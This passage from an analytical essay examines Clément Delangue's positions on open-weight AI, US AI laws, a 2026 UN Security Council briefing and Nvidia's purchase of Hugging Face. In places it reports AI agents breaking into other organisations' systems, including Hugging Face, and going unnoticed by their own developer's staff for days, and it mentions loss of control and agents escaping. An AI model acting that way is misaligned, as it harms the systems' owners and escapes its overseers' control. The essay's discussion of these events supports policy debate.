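| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Take precautions before training and release, commission audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
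| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

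Basing the full requirements on revenue instead of training cost favours newcomers. Suppose a start-up with almost no revenue spends $200 million training an open model above the computing threshold. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full, whereas SB 53 imposes only lighter duties, such as publishing a report on the model and disclosing serious incidents. Hugging Face, which passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, is also well below the revenue threshold. A firm trying to use the law against smaller competitors would be unlikely to write it this way.

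SB 53 also depends mostly on disclosure. It doesn't require a developer to control copies that others have downloaded, so it gives open developers little reason to withdraw. But it offers little protection if a dangerous model comes out, and a revenue test doesn't measure danger, since the start-up's model could be as capable as OpenAI's.

### The letter against a ban

The July 2026 attack was the kind of event that should have started this sequence, and the industry acted as if it might. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the attack, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo reports that OpenAI and Google added their names after publication. The following Monday, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is to build open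 tools for cyberdefence.

The ban under discussion gave closed labs a chance to outlaw their open competitors, but two of the largest signed against it. They gave up little by signing, because a company can oppose a ban and still favour requirements that few open developers could meet. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, and Fortune (2026) describes such models as a core future source of revenue for Nvidia. The ban was aimed at Chinese models, and Axios reported it on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission, so the White House was not simply reacting to frightening news from a closed lab.

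Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one. But he said he was terrified that people might soon use powerful models for cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a built-in advantage. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Whether open models add to the risk, he wrote, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

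This addresses Hugging Face's complaint about computing thresholds, since the trigger is a model's capabilities. It would still affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, watch for misuse and try again. Anyone testing an open model honestly has to assume that someone will remove the guardrails, so its developer may only be able to train a less capable model or withhold the weights. Delangue could fairly call that a disadvantage for open developers, though it would be unfair only if the tests exaggerated the danger.

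The quality of the tests therefore matters a great deal. Hugging Face argued in 2024 that evaluations were not yet mature enough to decide which models may be released. That objection has lost some force, because the results of a test of hacking ability can now be compared with a real break-in. Hugging Face also argued that developers' own tests may understate a model's harms, which is a reason to have the government do the testing.

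So far, fear of AI has led to fewer laws than either side expected. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House met AI companies in August 2026 to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that companies needed clear rules but were getting "constantly changing dictates".

### Delangue and Bengio at the United Nations

France called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September 2026. Jean-Noël Barrot, its foreign minister, said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he acted because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although both companies had promised better security. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about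 the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the ambassadors.

Delangue spoke last, by video. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant that attackers can have better AI than defenders, and a handful of firms and governments can have better AI than all the others. He said that frontier labs had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face months before it happened. He asked for global disclosure standards, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. His warning about fear concerned describing AI as human-like and using science-fiction imagery.

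Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that he understood why many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. But he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that many independent experts had validated it. METR's investigation confirms what the agents did in the July attack, but not his larger forecast, and he acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

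He did not side with the closed labs either. He rejected their claim that they are trapped in a race and said they could slow down if they chose. He argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and that they should need a licence and liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. These requirements would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic before almost anyone else.

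Both men regard the concentration of power as a grave threat and want companies to report incidents under common rules. Altman also asked for faster incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), but Delangue's demand for full traces is the strictest of the three. It would work best on closed models, because their operators hold the records, whereas someone running a downloaded model on a private machine can delete them.

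Their positions on fear are also compatible. Frightened governments may choose badly even when the danger is real, and Bengio himself advised channeling public concern into productive action.

They disagree about what makes AI dangerous. For Bengio, concentration of power is one of three threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Giving every company and country the same model would remove much of the asymmetry in power, but it would also give more people the means to misuse the model and create more places where an agent could escape. Delangue answers that defenders would be better armed too. That is a reasonable reply on misuse, at least where defence is no harder than attack, but a weaker one on loss of control. OpenAI had some of the world's most capable models in July, yet Perrigo reported that its staff were unaware for several days of what its own agents were doing.

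They disagree about licensing for the same reason. A licence that few developers can obtain makes the world less safe if the greatest danger is unequal access to capable models. But if the models themselves can cause a catastrophe, a developer who cannot show that altered copies are safe should not publish the weights, even though that leaves the most capable models in fewer hands.

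## The sale to Nvidia: open models and concentration of power

In June 2026 Delangue called the concentration of power, capabilities and wealth the biggest risk in AI. According to the venture firm Betaworks, he also told the Financial Times in 2026 that open models help fight this concentration. That September he agreed to sell Hugging Face to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

### Owning a model instead of renting one

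A company that uses a closed model is renting it. The developer can raise the price, change how the model behaves, turn a customer away or retire the model. The developer can do none of this to a customer who runs a downloaded copy of an open model. Several firms can also host the same open model for paying customers, which keeps prices down. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), Delangue contrasted a future in which everyone outsources AI to a few providers with one in which people own and build it themselves.

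Open weights do much less to spread the ability to make a new model. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for 2024 hardware, would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so finishing in three months would take about 12,000 chips. People who download the weights avoid that expense but still can't afford to train the successor. The developer also decides whether to publish the successor. If it doesn't, users keep the old model, which loses value as better closed models appear.

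The supply of chips stays concentrated too. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. In *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab* (2026), the host had said in March that Nvidia's strategy is to give away software and earn money on the hardware that runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic also use Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches from their models to an open one often still depends on Nvidia.

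### What the Chinese downloads measure

Delangue points to China as evidence that sharing works. In August, *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the Hub over the previous year, more than any other country's. Delangue explained that Chinese labs build on one another's published work, while the big American labs work in silos. He had argued in June 2025 that American labs each pay for the same expensive training, whereas Chinese labs such as DeepSeek spread the cost by releasing their models (TBPN Digest, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers*, 2025).

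Download counts are a poor guide to how much people use a model because they only record requests for files. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another's automated tests may download the same small model thousands of times. The counts also leave out use of ChatGPT and Claude, and downloads from other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

The figure also can't show that silos hold American labs back. The leading American labs sell access to their best models but don't release the weights, so they offer little to download. China's share of downloads would be high even if the American labs were better at research.

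Betaworks writes that open-weight models' share of production tokens, the units of text that models process for working products, rose from 28% to 62% in two months. This measure is closer to actual use, but so large a change more likely describes the customers of one or a few services than the whole industry.

Comparing the models' abilities is more informative. Perrigo reported in July that open models lagged by three to six months, and in early December the best open models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones. A lag that short partly supports Delangue, because it limits how long a few labs can keep an ability to themselves. But a few months can matter a great deal if the ability is breaking into computers, or if a lab uses its lead to develop the next model faster.

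Delangue has also claimed that sharing makes training ten times more efficient. Stan and TBPN Digest report his explanation of how sharing saves money, but they give no budgets to check that number against. A tenfold saving would require labs to duplicate nearly all their work. Suppose ten labs spend $100 million each, and half of each budget repeats what the others are doing. Sharing would cut the repeated half from $500 million to $50 million, and the total from $1 billion to $550 million, a large saving but less than twofold.

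Chinese labs do seem to get good results from limited hardware, and sharing may be one reason. Another may be training on the outputs of closed models such as OpenAI's, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025.

Using China as the example raises another problem. If one country's labs supply two-fifths of the Hub's downloads, a few companies or the Chinese government could sharply reduce the supply of new open models by stopping their release. Delangue's answer is more suppliers. When CNBC asked him in September whether China was still winning, he named Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and said he wanted to help every country build its own AI.

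### The forecasts

Delangue's hope that open models will spread power depends partly on their catching up. He predicted that they would match the best closed models in 2024, and they nearly did. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. But OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, and almost two years later open models are still behind. In August 2026 Delangue said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese models led at the frontier by the end of that year or the next. American closed models were still ahead in early December, so this probably won't happen before 2027.

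In November 2025, Delangue said that the supposed AI bubble was really a bubble in large language models (LLMs), according to Axios' *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says* (2025). He thought it might burst in 2026, and he expected companies to turn to smaller models specialised for particular jobs. In May 2026, in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble*, he said the bubble was in models sold as online services, where he saw too much spending on data centres and uncertain profit margins. If he is right, power should become less concentrated, because far more organisations can afford to train a small model than a large one.

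The bubble had not burst by early December 2026, so Delangue was wrong about the date. He had mentioned Anthropic's planned share sale on CNBC when describing the closed path, and the company went public in November in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. A high share price doesn't prove that the margins will last, so he may still be right that the bubble will burst.

The argument about specialised models has some support, mostly from people who sell them. Huang told CNBC that the security company CrowdStrike had built a cyberdefence system on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Roman Stanek, who runs the software company GoodData.AI, predicted that smaller, specialised models would eventually power 80% of AI applications (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). But Huang also recommended that companies use closed models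 as much as they can, because these models are ready-made and "incredibly good". He expects both open and closed models to grow, and Nvidia profits from both.

### What Nvidia has promised

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced the $12.93 billion purchase on 3 September. Shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who move to Nvidia can earn up to $1 billion in shares. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. Regulators still have to approve the deal. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to a filing cited by Fortune (2026).

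Delangue said he approached Huang in the summer because open-source AI needed more resources, scale and visibility. There were other bidders, and Deutscher reports that Salesforce had sought to buy the company. Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face would run independently inside Nvidia as a "neutral platform".

Huang's announcement contains most of the pledges. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* describes similar commitments in Nvidia's filing.

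| Subject | Nvidia's pledge | What Nvidia could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nobody has to use Nvidia's chips, and rival chips stay supported | Which chips get new features first |
| Clouds and hosting services | Developers choose their own | Which service handles a request by default |
| Models | The Hub will support open models from every developer | The order of search results and recommendations |
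| Sharing | Users can upload and download what they choose | How to moderate and gate what they upload |
| Usage data | None in Huang's announcement | Whether Nvidia's chip and model teams can see it |

The pledges protect developers' right to choose models but still let Nvidia influence their decisions. Few people will look through three million models, and many will pick one near the top of a list. Nvidia would control that list, where the more than 500 models it has published on the Hub compete with everyone else's.

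Routing raises the same problem. A router is software that picks a model or a hosting service for each request. A default that favoured services running on Nvidia's chips would not break any of Huang's promises. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) singled out this kind of steering as the main thing to watch for.

The data may be as valuable to Nvidia as the rankings. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Deutscher that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press reported it, and could plan its chips accordingly. Its rivals would not have this information. Huang's pledges have no end date, and he named nobody outside Nvidia to enforce them.

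*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 28 October 2026) reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, adds that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, but a company can use such inducements to sell its hardware while keeping a promise never to require it.

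### From many investors to one owner

Large technology companies owned part of Hugging Face well before the sale. Salesforce Ventures led a $235 million investment in 2023 that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion, and Google, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm took part. Several of these investors compete with one another, which made it hard for any one of them to use the Hub to its own advantage.

Delangue had seemed keen to keep the company independent. In 2022 he told Forbes he wanted it to be the first to go public with an emoji as its ticker symbol. Fortune's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company later refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, which would have bought a stake of about 7%. The refusal came in late 2025, and the company wanted to stay independent, according to Artificial Studio (2026), which cites the Financial Times.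 Delangue agreed to sell the whole company within about six weeks of the publication, on 20 July 2026, of an interview in which he and colleagues discussed competition and consolidation.

He gave CNBC two reasons for the change. The July attack had shown how much defenders needed open models, and the industry was dividing between closed services and models that anyone could own. These reasons explain why the company would want more money, but not why it had to come from a single buyer. The company doesn't appear to have been desperate, since Artificial Studio notes that Delangue had called it close to profitable in July.

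### Huang's resignation and the December interview

Huang resigned on 12 November. Delangue wrote on X that it was a very sad day and that he would fight harder than ever for open-source AI (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang had vouched for the Hub's openness in person. Until the board reinstated him 11 days later, nobody outside Nvidia could be sure that his successor would feel bound by that assurance.

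On 6 December, Margaret Brennan asked Delangue whether he still trusted Nvidia with his company (CBS News, *Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*, 2026). "Yeah, we do," he said, according to International Business Times' *Hugging Face CEO Says Super Excited to Join Nvidia, Defends Jensen Huang* (2026). He likened the scandal to a smear campaign and said it was not really based on facts.

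Huang denies having shared sensitive information, and Delangue may be right about him. But it was early to dismiss the reports while Nvidia's board was still investigating, and Delangue had a large financial interest in the deal going through. Even if Huang were fully cleared, the Hub's users still wouldn't know how Nvidia will treat rival chips.

### Does the sale contradict his argument?

The case that the sale concentrates power starts from Delangue's own ranking of risks. Nvidia already dominates AI chips, and its finance chief says it has invested nearly $50 billion in labs developing advanced models. It also contributes more open models to the Hub than anyone else, and would now own the Hub itself, where 18 million developers look for models. The analyst Kerravala calls this "the most upstream position in the AI stack", because developers choose a model before they choose a cloud or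 a chip. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would be paid for their stakes and lose whatever influence came with them. Full ownership is hard to defend if a 7% stake was too much for Hugging Face's independence in 2025.

In Delangue's defence, Nvidia gains customers when more organisations train and run their own models, whereas closed labs lose customers when good models are free. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to keep the Hub full of models from every source. Developers who came to distrust the Hub could leave with the weights they had downloaded, and a competitor could host any model whose licence allowed it. On this view, Delangue has found open models a backer rich enough to compete with the closed labs, and control over models would become less concentrated even if control over chips did not.

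That defence is convincing for models but much less so for chips. Nvidia benefits from a wide choice of models, but not from making it easier to run them on AMD's hardware. Kerravala, who expects the deal to make open models easier to adopt, still advises companies to design systems that can move to other chips. Leaving the Hub would also be harder than copying files, because developers publish there to reach the millions of people who already use it.

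The sale could also expose the Hub to more political pressure. Nvidia's filing lists possible limits on open and Chinese models among the risks to the deal. Hugging Face has to obey American law whoever owns it, but Nvidia also needs Washington's permission to export its most advanced chips. Nvidia would therefore have more to lose than an independent Hugging Face by resisting an informal request to remove Chinese models.

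Regulators could reduce these dangers by approving the sale only if Nvidia agrees to publish how the Hub ranks models, treat rival chips the same as its own and keep usage data from its chip designers. Without such conditions, the Hub's users will depend on Nvidia's goodwill, much as customers of a closed model depend on its developer's, though they will keep the weights they have already downloaded.
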